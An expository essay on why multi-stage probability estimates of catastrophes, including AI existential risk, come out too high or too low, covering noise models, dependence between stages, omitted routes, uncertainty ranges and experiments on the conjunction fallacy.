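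A long list of steps can make an estimate much too low even when each step gets a high probability. Suppose the right probability for an event is 90%, and somebody presents it as 24 steps that must all happen. A reader who gives each step 95% ends up with 29%. To reach 90%, she would have to give each step 99.6%, a probability many people would hesitate to give even once. In the noise model, a d of less than 0.05 is enough to turn 99.6% into 95%.

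The need for such extreme numbers may also be a sign that the same underlying fact determines most of the 24 items, so they are not really separate.

### Stages judged on a condition

Every stage after the first requires a conditional probability, and Costello and Watts did not intend their original model for those. When they extended it in 2016, they assumed that a person judging the probability of A given B first picks out the episodes containing B, then counts how many of them contain A, and can make errors in both steps.

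Suppose a disaster has a probability of 2% and leads to the collapse of a society in 90% of cases, and that the collapse never happens without it. Among 1,000 episodes, 20 contain the disaster. With d at 0.1, the person recognises 18 of them and wrongly includes 98 of the other 980, so most of the cases she uses to judge what follows the disaster don't contain one. Her estimate for the second stage averages 21% instead of 90%.

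Noise can thus produce the failure to update on imagined events that Yudkowsky described, and in this model the failure is worst when the earlier stage is rare. The product is still too high, at 2.5% instead of 1.8%, because the person overestimates the probability of the disaster by a larger factor than she underestimates the probability of its consequences.

Zhu and colleagues doubted that people judge conditional probabilities this way. Someone asked whether a well-secured coconut will fall if hit imagines that case, rather than imagining throws at all kinds of coconuts and discarding most of them. In their model, the simple formula therefore applies to conditional probabilities too, and the 90% in the example would become 82%.

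The two models differ when events are strongly related, so the researchers tested pairs of weather words such as "icy" and "frosty". In two experiments, their own model matched the average answers better. This is some support for applying the simple formula to the stages of a chain. But people who judge whether an icy day will be frosty have seen many icy days, so their task is much easier than imagining the aftermath of something that has never happened.

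Noise may have the opposite effect when people judge a probability by inference rather than estimate it descriptively. In the model in *Probability Theory Plus Noise* (Costello and Watts, 2018), noise moves descriptive estimates toward the middle of the scale and inferential judgements away from it. Estimates of unprecedented events rely heavily on inference. If noise turned 95% into 98% and 5% into 2%, all the errors above would change direction. The product of six 95% stages would be estimated at 89%, which is too high, and the product of three 5% stages would be estimated about 16 times too low.

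### Events that depend on one another

An estimator who forgets to condition each step on the earlier ones gets the product wrong even if her judgement has no noise. Suppose two generators in a hospital basement each fail in 10% of emergencies, and a flood that stops one will often stop the other. If the second fails in half the cases in which the first does, the chance that both fail is 5%. Ignoring this positive dependence and multiplying 10% by 10% gives 1%, a fifth of the true figure.

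Negative dependence has the opposite effect. Suppose a catastrophe requires two laboratory accidents, one in each half of a decade, and each normally has a probability of 20%. An analyst who multiplies these figures gets 4%. But if the laboratory tightens its procedures after the first accident, the probability of the second may fall to 5%. The correct figure is then 1%, so the analyst's estimate is four times too high. The same applies to any chain in which an early stage would serve as a warning, because people would then act to prevent the later stages.

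Past success doesn't always justify confidence about the next step. If engineers have repaired every fault only after it caused trouble, their perfect repair record gives little reason to think they will catch the next fault in advance. A record of anticipating each fault before it did harm would justify more confidence. An estimator therefore has to decide what the earlier stages would reveal before she can tell whether they raise or lower the later probabilities.

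Ignoring positive dependence between stages can cause a larger absolute error than ignoring negative dependence. Six stages that each have an overall probability of 50% give a product of 1.6%. If the stages always happen together, the true probability is 50%, and if they can't all happen, it is zero. The product can therefore be as much as 48 percentage points too low but at most 1.6 points too high. In relative terms, the overestimate can be the larger error, because 1.6% is too high by an infinite factor when the true probability is zero.

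### Errors that cancel on average

Some errors don't lean toward the middle, and an estimator may be too high as often as too low at each stage, and by as much on average. If the errors at different stages are also independent, the product is right on average. Suppose two stages both deserve 50%, and people say 40% or 60% equally often. The four possible products are 16%, 24%, 24% and 36%, which average 25%, the right answer. The same holds for any number of stages, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages.

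Errors often come from a common source, though. A gloomy person may go too high at every stage of a catastrophe and a cheerful one too low. If everybody in the example says either 40% twice or 60% twice, the average product rises to 26%. The effect grows quickly with the number of stages. Suppose the right probability for each of six stages is 50%, but half of the estimators say 30% throughout and the other half say 70%. Their products are 0.07% and 11.8%, which average 5.9%, nearly four times the right answer of 1.6%. The errors can be correlated in this way even when the events themselves are fully independent.

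The average can also be right when most people are wrong in the same direction. If the six errors are independent instead, so that each estimator says 30% or 70% at random for each stage, the average product is exactly right. Yet about two thirds of the estimators get an answer that is too low, even though none of them tends to go low at any stage. The median answer is 0.9%, and a minority with large overestimates brings up the average.

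### Chains of safeguards and sums of routes

If survival requires six safeguards to hold, and the correct probability for each is 95%, then the probability of survival is 74%. With d at 0.1, each safeguard is estimated at 86% instead, which lowers the estimated probability of survival to 40% and raises the estimated risk of disaster from 26% to 60%.

The error in the total is the same whether the estimator thinks about each safeguard's success or its failure, because in the noise model a person who gives a safeguard an 86% chance of holding also gives it a 14% chance of failing. The error comes from multiplying probabilities that have each moved toward the middle.

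Pessimists about AI sometimes argue that two dozen things will change when AI systems go from being weaker than people to being stronger, and that developers can't be expected to get all of them right on the first attempt. Readers who give each change a 95% chance of going well will put the chance of failure at 71%, even if the correct figure is only 10%.

An optimist can object that the two dozen problems may share a solution. Programs learned to make pictures that people enjoy because better general methods helped with hands, birds, composition and colour together. One could once have argued that no program would ever do this, because it would have to master each of those difficult skills. This example doesn't show that the problems with powerful AI also share a solution, but if they do, multiplying separate success rates overstates the danger.

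Dependence between failures can raise or lower a risk, depending on how the safeguards are arranged. Suppose two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. If a single failure is fatal, the risk is 19% when the failures are independent and 10% when they always occur together. If both must fail, the risk is 1% when the failures are independent and 10% when they always occur together. An estimator who overlooks a common cause therefore overestimates the risk in the first arrangement and underestimates it in the second.

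Adding up the probabilities of separate routes to extinction creates a similar problem. Costello and Watts calculated that if a person judges n mutually exclusive events separately, the sum of her answers exceeds her direct answer for the whole by (n − 1)d on average. Suppose there are ten such routes, the right probability for each is 0.1%, for a total of 1%, and d is 0.01. She would give each route about 1.1%, for a total of 11%, but would say about 2% if asked for the total directly. Many writers say that the danger is "disjunctive" without writing down a sum, which can leave the reader with an exaggerated total and no numbers to check.

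Simple addition also ignores any overlap between routes. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, studied this effect using a production line with four independent steps, each with its own risk of introducing an error. With risks of 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, the sum is 8%, and the exact chance of at least one error is 7.8%. In 10,000 simulated lines, addition was almost exact when the correct total was below about 20%, but too high above that. Most published estimates of extinction from particular causes are small, so for them, overrating each route is a greater worry than ignoring the overlap.

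### Multiplying compared with averaging

Errors in the stages can distort a product so badly that another way of combining the stages might do better. People seem to use one when they work without a calculator. Juslin (2015), in *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, argued that they usually add or average pieces of information because multiplying overloads working memory.

He pointed to studies of football bettors who had bet regularly for at least ten years and could translate odds into probabilities very accurately. When researchers added a likely result to a bet on an unlikely one, the bettors judged the combined bet more probable and would pay more for it, although the addition could only make the bet harder to win. An average behaves the same way, since adding a high number raises it.

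Averaging is wrong in principle, but Juslin reported, from earlier work with Nilsson and Winman, that it often does as well as the rules of probability when the inputs are noisy, as when they come from small samples. For example, with the six stages of 0.95 and d at 0.1, the person states 86% for each stage, so their average is also 86%. The right answer is 74%, so the average is about 12 percentage points too high, while the product, 40%, is about 33 points too low.

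Averaging is little help with small risks, because an average can never be lower than the least likely stage. If a person judges each of three 5% stages to be 14%, the average is over a thousand times too high, while the product is 22 times too high. An analyst who wants to know whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand has to multiply, so reducing the error means improving the judgements that go into the product.

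The tendency to average does give a reason for caution about direct estimates. People who publish a chain normally multiply the stages with a calculator, which avoids the bettors' mistake. But someone who thinks about the same stages and gives only an overall number may average them without noticing, which would make the estimate too high.

### The highest estimate on a list

Estimates of existential risk may also seem too high because people pay most attention to the highest ones. Suppose researchers assess fifty hazards, each with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. For each hazard, they estimate 1% one time in ten and zero otherwise. The estimates are right on average, and their sum averages the correct 5%. But there is a 99.5% chance that at least one hazard gets an estimate of 1%, and anyone looking for the greatest danger will then find one that seems ten times as likely as it is.

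This effect is called the optimizer's curse. A hazard can reach the top of the list either by being dangerous or by being overestimated, so the top estimate is probably too high. The effect gets stronger as people assess more hazards. With only ten on the list, the chance of a tenfold overestimate at the top would be 65%. Larger errors also strengthen it, so poorly understood hazards are more likely to top the list by mistake than well-studied ones such as asteroid impacts.

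The curse comes from selecting the highest estimates, not directly from breaking an estimate into steps. It would affect fifty direct estimates as much as fifty chains with the same scatter, and it is no reason to lower an estimate for a hazard chosen before anyone saw the numbers. But long chains can make it worse, because independent errors in many factors spread the products over a wide range. Even chains that understate most hazards can overstate the one ranked highest.

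A careful reader would therefore lower the top estimate, just as an experienced bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks the item is worth, because winning would suggest that she had overvalued it. How far to lower it depends on how large the errors are and how much the true risks differ. If one hazard really is far more dangerous than the rest, it will usually rank first because its true risk is high, and the correction should be small. Nobody has observed the true risks of extinction, so any calculation of the correction relies on an assumption about how they are distributed.

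## What a chain leaves out

An analyst could estimate every stage of a chain correctly and still underestimate the probability of the catastrophe. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all the stages happen, but the catastrophe may also come about by a route that skips some of them. As long as the chain ends in the catastrophe itself, a correct product is therefore a lower bound on its probability.

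### Adding up the other paths

Write S₁, S₂ and S₃ for three stages and X for the catastrophe, with a comma meaning "and". Sorting all possible histories by the first stage that fails to happen gives the full sum:

P(X) = P(S₁, S₂, S₃, X) + P(not S₁, X) + P(S₁, not S₂, X) + P(S₁, S₂, not S₃, X)

The four cases are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so the probability of catastrophe is the sum of four terms, one for each case. A chain includes only the first. Each of the others is the probability of leaving the chain at a particular step, multiplied by the probability that the catastrophe then happens anyway.

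In the earlier laboratory example, a pathogen had a 50% chance of escaping, a 40% chance of then spreading and a 10% chance of then defeating containment. Suppose that defeating containment always leads to a pandemic, but that the pathogen can also cause one in other ways.

| History | Probability | Chance of a pandemic | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape, spread, containment fails | 2% | 100% | 2.0% |
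| No escape, but somebody may release it on purpose | 50% | 4% | 2.0% |
| Escape without spread, but it may escape again | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Escape and spread, containment holds, but it may return from an animal host | 18% | 5% | 0.9% |

The chain's 2% is correct for its own path, but the probability of a pandemic is 5.2%.

Dividing the chain's answer by the share of catastrophes that pass through every stage gives the same total:

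P(X) = P(S₁, S₂, S₃, X) ÷ P(S₁, S₂, S₃ | X)

Here the chain covers only 38% of the outcome's total probability. When that share is close to 100%, the outcome rarely happens without every stage happening, so the chain leaves out little. For example, a tennis player has to get through every round to win a knockout tournament, so multiplying her chances in each round leaves nothing out.

The risk a chain omits at a given stage can't exceed the chance of leaving the chain there. If the first stage is 97% likely, catastrophes that happen without it can add at most three percentage points to the total. Unlikely stages leave far more room for other routes, and they are also what makes the product small, so a chain that ends at 2% barely limits the total risk.

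An analyst can recover some of the missing probability by defining the stages more broadly, though broader stages are harder to judge. If the first stage were "the pathogen gets out by any means", it would include the deliberate release. But accident records would no longer be enough to estimate it, because they contain little information about sabotage.

The final stages of a chain can have the same gap as the early ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a sequence in which AI causes harm, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, a civilisation-wide catastrophe follows, and humanity fails to recover. They add that a real case might enter this sequence partway through, or avoid the catastrophe altogether. People might hand over important decisions to AI systems bit by bit until they had permanently lost control of their future, without any acute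 disaster. If K is the civilisation-wide catastrophe and E is an existential outcome of any kind, then

P(E) = P(K) × P(E|K) + P(E, not K)

If the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a 5% chance of being permanent if it does, the first term is 0.5%. Adding a 1% chance of a gradual and permanent loss of control would triple the total to 1.5%. These numbers are illustrative, as Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities.

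They also object to estimating the risk of every kind of AI disaster by multiplying the same factors, such as an AI's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world. If any factor is zero, the whole risk comes out as zero, yet a person can do great harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy. Separate estimates for each kind of disaster avoid this problem, provided the analyst subtracts the overlaps when adding them up.

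When a chain lists the steps needed for survival, omitting other routes to survival makes the estimated risk too high. Suppose an analyst says that humanity survives only if three safeguards hold, each with an independent 90% chance. Multiplying these gives a 73% chance of survival and a 27% risk of extinction. But if humanity would in fact survive 40% of the time when at least one safeguard fails, through luck or improvisation, the risk is only 16%. Her 27% is therefore an upper bound on the risk.

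### The chance that the argument is flawed

Some omitted routes are ones that nobody has thought of, and a mistake in the reasoning can hide a danger just as well. Ord and colleagues dealt with such failures through a formula, which lay behind their correction from one in a billion to one in a million. Let A mean that the argument behind an estimate is sound. The catastrophe happens either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so

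P(X) = P(X, A) + P(X, not A)

Applying the chain rule to each term gives

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). A report that concludes catastrophe is impossible sets only P(X|A) to zero. P(X) can still be above zero because the argument may be unsound.

The size and direction of the correction become clear when P(X|A) is subtracted from both sides:

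P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)]

The correction raises the estimate if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound, and lowers it if the catastrophe is less likely. It cannot move the estimate by more than the probability of a flaw. Suppose a chain gives a 5% risk and has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed. The corrected figure is 8% if the risk given a serious flaw is 20%, and 4.2% if that risk is 1%. The correction raises nearly every extremely low estimate, like the one in a billion above. But many published estimates of existential risk from AI are several per cent or more, and for those the formula alone doesn't determine whether the correction raises or lowers the estimate.

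Their main case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists' safety report gave no probability and said that there was no significant risk. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so Ord and colleagues asked how small the second term of the formula would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the limit is

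P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

They assumed for the sake of argument that only one safety case in 10,000 of this apparent quality contains a serious error. To meet the limit, the chance of disaster given such an error would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question. They stressed that the numbers were illustrative, but said they could find no plausible combination that met the limit without further argument.

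A statistical study of biomedical papers gives some evidence of how often arguments fail. It estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, although it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

A closer comparison is the safety case for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. A key paper in that case put the risk from one feared form of matter below two in a billion for each year of operation. Its argument took about 30 steps. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. Because the steps supported a claim of safety, an error in any of them would be a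 reason to raise the estimated risk.

That safety case had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Five years after the machine started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival alone didn't show that the collisions were safe. The gap hadn't hidden a danger, though. When they corrected for it, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year, a tighter upper limit than the original paper's.

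This is only one case, but it illustrates why P(X|not A) is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so treating the outcome as completely uncertain once a flaw is found will set P(X|not A) too high. Ignoring the possibility of flaws in effect sets it equal to P(X|A). Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody has much idea what value to use.

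Additional arguments can reduce the uncertainty. The collider's safety report first argued that several theories predict tiny black holes would evaporate. It then argued that any that didn't evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth or other bodies and revealed any danger. Finally, it argued that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers part of the case in which the previous one fails. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000 if they are independent, but higher if they rely on the same physics.

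One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues replied that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also applied the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and a report's estimate of one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that the correct figure is one in a million, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

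If an estimate already includes a term for unlisted routes to catastrophe, adding an allowance for a flawed model can count the same risk twice, because the flaw may be that the model missed a route.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

An estimator may also be unsure what number to give a stage. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how much can depend on whether she uses a single number or a range. Its example is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilisation remains detectable. Many published estimates imply that the galaxy should contain numerous civilisations, yet nobody has found one, a conflict known as the Fermi paradox.

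In their simplest example, Sandberg and colleagues multiply nine factors to get the chance that a star gives rise to intelligent life. They assume we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally plausible. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number with intelligent life is then 100, and the chance that there are none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they instead repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, no star had intelligent life in 21% of the simulations.

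The expected number, averaged over all the simulations, is still 100, but that average depends heavily on a minority of simulations in which most factors are high. Half of the simulations give an expected number below about nine, and some give far less than one. The single-number calculation treated the chance per star as known, and each of the 100 billion stars as a separate trial with that chance. But the same unknown factors apply to every star, so if one factor is tiny, the chance is tiny for all of them.

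Sandberg and colleagues then applied the method to the real equation in two ways. In the first, they collected published values for each of the seven factors and recombined them at random. The mean number of civilisations was 53 million and the median was 100, but 30% of the combinations gave fewer than one. In the second, they used ranges based on their own reading of the science. The mean was 27 million and the median was 0.32. These ranges gave a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, so finding no aliens would be unsurprising.

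The second result depends strongly on the factor for the origin of life, for which they used a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. A critic rebuilt the model and gave this factor a range drawn from published values, like the ranges for the other factors. In the reconstruction, this change lowered the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 0.004%, but the chance that we are alone in the galaxy stayed at about 50%.

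The critic also saw a bias in the method. A fraction can't be higher than one but can be extremely close to zero, so greater uncertainty mostly adds very low values. Learning that life could begin in several unfamiliar ways should raise the estimate, but it might widen the range and so lower it. The equation also omits some routes, such as life spreading from one planet to another.

### Mean, median and geometric mean

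A two-stage example shows how using ranges affects the product. Suppose an analyst thinks each stage has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely, and that the value for one stage tells her nothing about the value for the other. If she used a single number for each stage, she would multiply 50% by 50% and get 25%. If she used both values, she would get four equally likely products: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%.

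The mean of the four is still 25%, but the median and the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of all four) have both fallen to 9%. Because the geometric mean averages orders of magnitude, a few very small values can lower it a lot.

For a single event, the probability to act on is the mean. The event has a 1%, 9%, 9% or 81% chance of happening in the four kinds of case, so over many repetitions it would happen 25% of the time. Unrelated ranges, like the independent errors described earlier, don't change the average product, provided that each single number was the mean of its range. If both stages always had the same value, the mean would rise to 41%.

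Uncertainty about a risk matters when the same unknown probability applies many times, as it does across the stars in the galaxy. If the risk of extinction is known to be 1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving 200 years is 13%. If the annual risk is fixed but equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average risk in the first year is still 1%, but the chance of surviving 200 years is 42%. Using only the average risk in a calculation over many years can therefore overstate the danger.

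### An attempt to dissolve AI risk

The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* applied the method of Sandberg and colleagues to the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI. It was an entry in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation whose own central estimate of that risk was 15% if somebody builds artificial general intelligence. For the essay, 42 people interested in AI risk estimated the probabilities of six stages adapted from Carlsmith's report. The average answers for the stages ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall probability, the respondents gave an average of 23.2%. The 14 who described themselves as at least marginally expert gave higher figures, 29.6% by stages and 39.1% directly.

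The author then made 5,000 artificial forecasts, each combining six answers picked at random from different respondents. More than half put the risk below 3%. The geometric mean of their odds (the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) gave a risk of 1.6%. On this view, intuition misleads people because they expect high and low answers to cancel out. In a chain, a 10% at one stage cuts the product to a tenth, and even a 100% at the next stage can't raise it again.

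The mechanism does lower the median and the geometric mean, but it doesn't lower the mean. The 18.7% was a product of six geometric means of odds, whereas the ordinary means of the survey answers multiply to 9.7%. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 forecasts was also about 9.7%, so sampling from the range of answers left the mean roughly unchanged.

Several readers argued that the ordinary mean is the fair betting probability. In the author's simulations, the risk had about a 5% chance of being 50% or more. Those cases alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, which is already more than 1.6%. Supporters of the geometric mean of odds point to two large comparisons in which it combined different people's forecasts better than the mean and the median did. Those results are a better reason to use it for pooling the respondents' opinions than for weighing possible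 worlds, one of which is actual.

Readers also objected that mixing different people's answers hides a person's tendency to be gloomy or cheerful about every stage. The author called this the strongest argument against the method, but found only modest correlations among the answers and expected the main conclusion to hold. When a reader proposed a test, the author multiplied each respondent's own six answers and compared the results with the mixed forecasts.

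| How the answers were combined | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Picked at random from different respondents | About 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubled the mean. Because some survey answers were missing, the two rows aren't based on exactly the same data, but the difference is large given how modest the correlations looked.

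The lowest answers also strongly affected the result. When the author left out the top and bottom tenth of the answers for each stage, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Whether to leave out the lowest answers depends on whether they came from careful people who doubted a particular stage or from people who hadn't thought much about the question, and the survey provided no way to distinguish the two groups.

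The author argued that the spread matters more than any average, and gave the example of buying a house in a neighbourhood where a careless electrician wired some of the homes. A 10% yearly risk of fire may mean that most houses have a 1% risk and a few have a 50% risk, so the owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to buy expensive insurance or replace the wires. The author thought funders should likewise put more money into learning whether the risk from AI is low or high.

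This is good advice if the spread reflects a fact that somebody could discover, but a survey of single numbers doesn't show whether it does. Two respondents may both answer 50%, one because they believe the outcome is a matter of chance, and the other because they are sure the problem is either very easy or very hard but don't know which. Further research could change the second person's answer a great deal and the first person's hardly at all.

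Other readers objected that all 5,000 artificial forecasts used the same six stages. If AI can also cause a catastrophe without going through all six, the forecasts leave that possibility out. The author agreed that this uncertainty about the model needed a separate study.

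## Experiments on how naming the parts changes a judged probability

When a step-by-step estimate is lower than a person's direct estimate, the direct estimate may be wrong, because people tend to overestimate the probability of events that need several things to happen. Laboratory experiments with bets and stories show when they do this. Other experiments show that naming the parts of an event changes the probability people give it, even if the new description covers the same possibilities.

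### Bets on marbles

Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between gambles in *On the subjective probability of compound events*. Some depended on a single event and others on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described three of these gambles in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time | 48% |
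| Draw red once from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the bet on seven reds in a row to the bet on the single draw, and most preferred the single draw to the bet on at least one red. Both times the majority chose the bet they were less likely to win.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, which means starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. Someone judging the chance of seven reds in a row starts from 90%, the chance of red on each draw, and doesn't lower it enough, while someone judging the chance of at least one red starts from 10% and doesn't raise it enough.

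Even an irrelevant number can act as an anchor. In another experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members are African countries. Their median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Anchoring also affects rapid multiplication. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. Their median estimate was 2,250 when the sequence started with 8 and 512 when it started with 1. The right answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little for the rest, which left their estimates too low because the product grows at each step. A product of probabilities shrinks at each step, so the same habit leaves the estimate too high.

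Anchoring can therefore make a correct product look too low. An estimator who rightly gives each of seven independent stages a 90% probability will calculate 48% for the whole event. If her direct impression was 70%, she may think the multiplication is wrong when her impression was too high. When any one of several routes could lead to the event, her direct impression will tend to be too low, so a correct total may look alarmist. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to underestimate the chance of a nuclear reactor failing, because a fault in any one of many essential components can cause it.

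The bets show the direction of the error but little about its size, because even a slight misjudgement could lead someone to prefer a 48% chance to a 50% one. Other researchers asked people to estimate the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, reported that people generally gave two events together a higher probability than the product of their own estimates for each event. However, Costello and Watts showed that random noise in judgement can also produce such a gap.

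### Stories with causes in them

A person commits the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, even though adding a detail can never raise a probability.

In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. The students seem to have judged by resemblance, since Linda sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller.

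The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" for another group, and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training in statistics helped more. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the same error.

Medical knowledge did little to stop doctors from judging a combination of symptoms more probable than one of those symptoms alone. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians short case descriptions and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% ranked a rare symptom together with a common one above the rare symptom alone. Of 62 physicians asked how they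 had read the question, 60 said they had not assumed that the patient had only the symptom listed.

The experiments most similar to estimates of existential risk involved events that cause one another. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. Some judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and gave an average of 0.14%. Others judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

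A group of 245 students showed a smaller effect. They gave a probability of 2.2% to a North American flood that would drown more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a California earthquake that would cause such a flood.

In both cases, people may have judged the more detailed story too likely, or those who read only about the outcome may have failed to think of a way it could happen. The averages don't show which explanation is right, and Tversky and Kahneman allowed for both. Someone who estimates the probability of extinction directly could overestimate it if they have a vivid story in mind, or underestimate it if they can't think of how it would happen.

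Tversky and Kahneman found that people more often make the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone when the two seem linked. They told 115 students that a man, Mr F., had been picked at random from a health survey. Of these students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the researchers asked another group about Mr F.'s heart attack and the age of an unrelated Mr G., the error rate fell to 29%.

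In a question about a student runner, 48% of 96 students ranked the combination of a fast second half-mile and a mile in under four minutes as more likely than either one alone. Averaging, which Juslin thought people often use instead of multiplication, can't fully explain such answers, because an average can't be higher than both of the numbers being averaged.

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people anchor on the conditional probability, the chance of the effect once the cause has happened. In a numerical version of the heart question, students who made the error estimated on average that 45% of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Other students estimated that 59% of men over 55 had had one. The lower figure suggests that people don't simply answer the conditional question by mistake, though the conditional probability may pull their answers upward. If the same happens with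 longer chains, a direct estimate of a catastrophe's probability will be too close to the probability of its last step.

Small changes to the numerical question made the error much rarer.

| What students estimated | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages of all the men surveyed | 65% |
| The same, but also the percentage over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| The same, but also the number over 55 | 11% |

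An estimator who uses decomposition also estimates each part before the whole. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that decomposition and calculation give "some protection" against the conjunction fallacy, although people usually still have to judge the parts by intuition. They warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the error rates they found don't show how common the fallacy is in ordinary judgement.

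### Branches missing from a diagram

Whoever lists the parts can also affect the answer by leaving some out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into four to eight branches. People then judged what share of the failures each branch accounted for.

When the researchers removed some branches, people should have moved the failures that belonged there to the branch for all other problems. Even mechanics raised their figure for other problems by only half as much as they should have, and people who weren't mechanics adjusted much less. Suppose people who see a full diagram attribute 40% of failures to two of its branches and 5% to other problems. When those two branches are removed, the figure for other problems should rise to 45%. Someone who adjusts as little as the mechanics did will say 25% and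 assign the remaining 20 percentage points to the branches still shown.

An analyst who lists routes to extinction and adds an allowance for everything else is therefore likely to make the allowance too small, which makes the total too low. When an estimate instead multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, forgetting a necessary step makes the result too high. If the forgotten step has a 30% chance of happening, the result will be more than three times too high.

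This application requires an extra assumption, because the people in the experiment divided up failures that had already happened. They could misjudge the share of each cause without changing their estimate of how often cars fail. Also, not everyone neglects missing causes. Kaufman's first cryonics model included a large allowance for unspecified ones.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when the diagram showed it as two branches. Adding detail to the whole diagram had only small effects, so a longer list doesn't always change people's judgments much.

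### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation of how naming the parts changes a judgement. They assumed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and may give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its only alternative, then

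judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

The probabilities of the two alternatives then add up to 100%. But if H is a general description that covers two separate possibilities, A and B, the theory says that

s(H) ≤ s(A or B) ≤ s(A) + s(B)

Naming A and B in the description can raise its support by reminding people of possibilities they had forgotten or drawing attention to them. Judging A and B separately and adding their support can raise the total further.

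Suppose a machine has broken down from one of three equally likely causes. Each cause has a support of 1 when named, but the other two together have a support of only 1.5 when described as "something else". People asked about each cause in turn will give it a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 40%, so the three answers will add up to 120%. This pattern, in which the parts add up to more than the whole, is called subadditivity.

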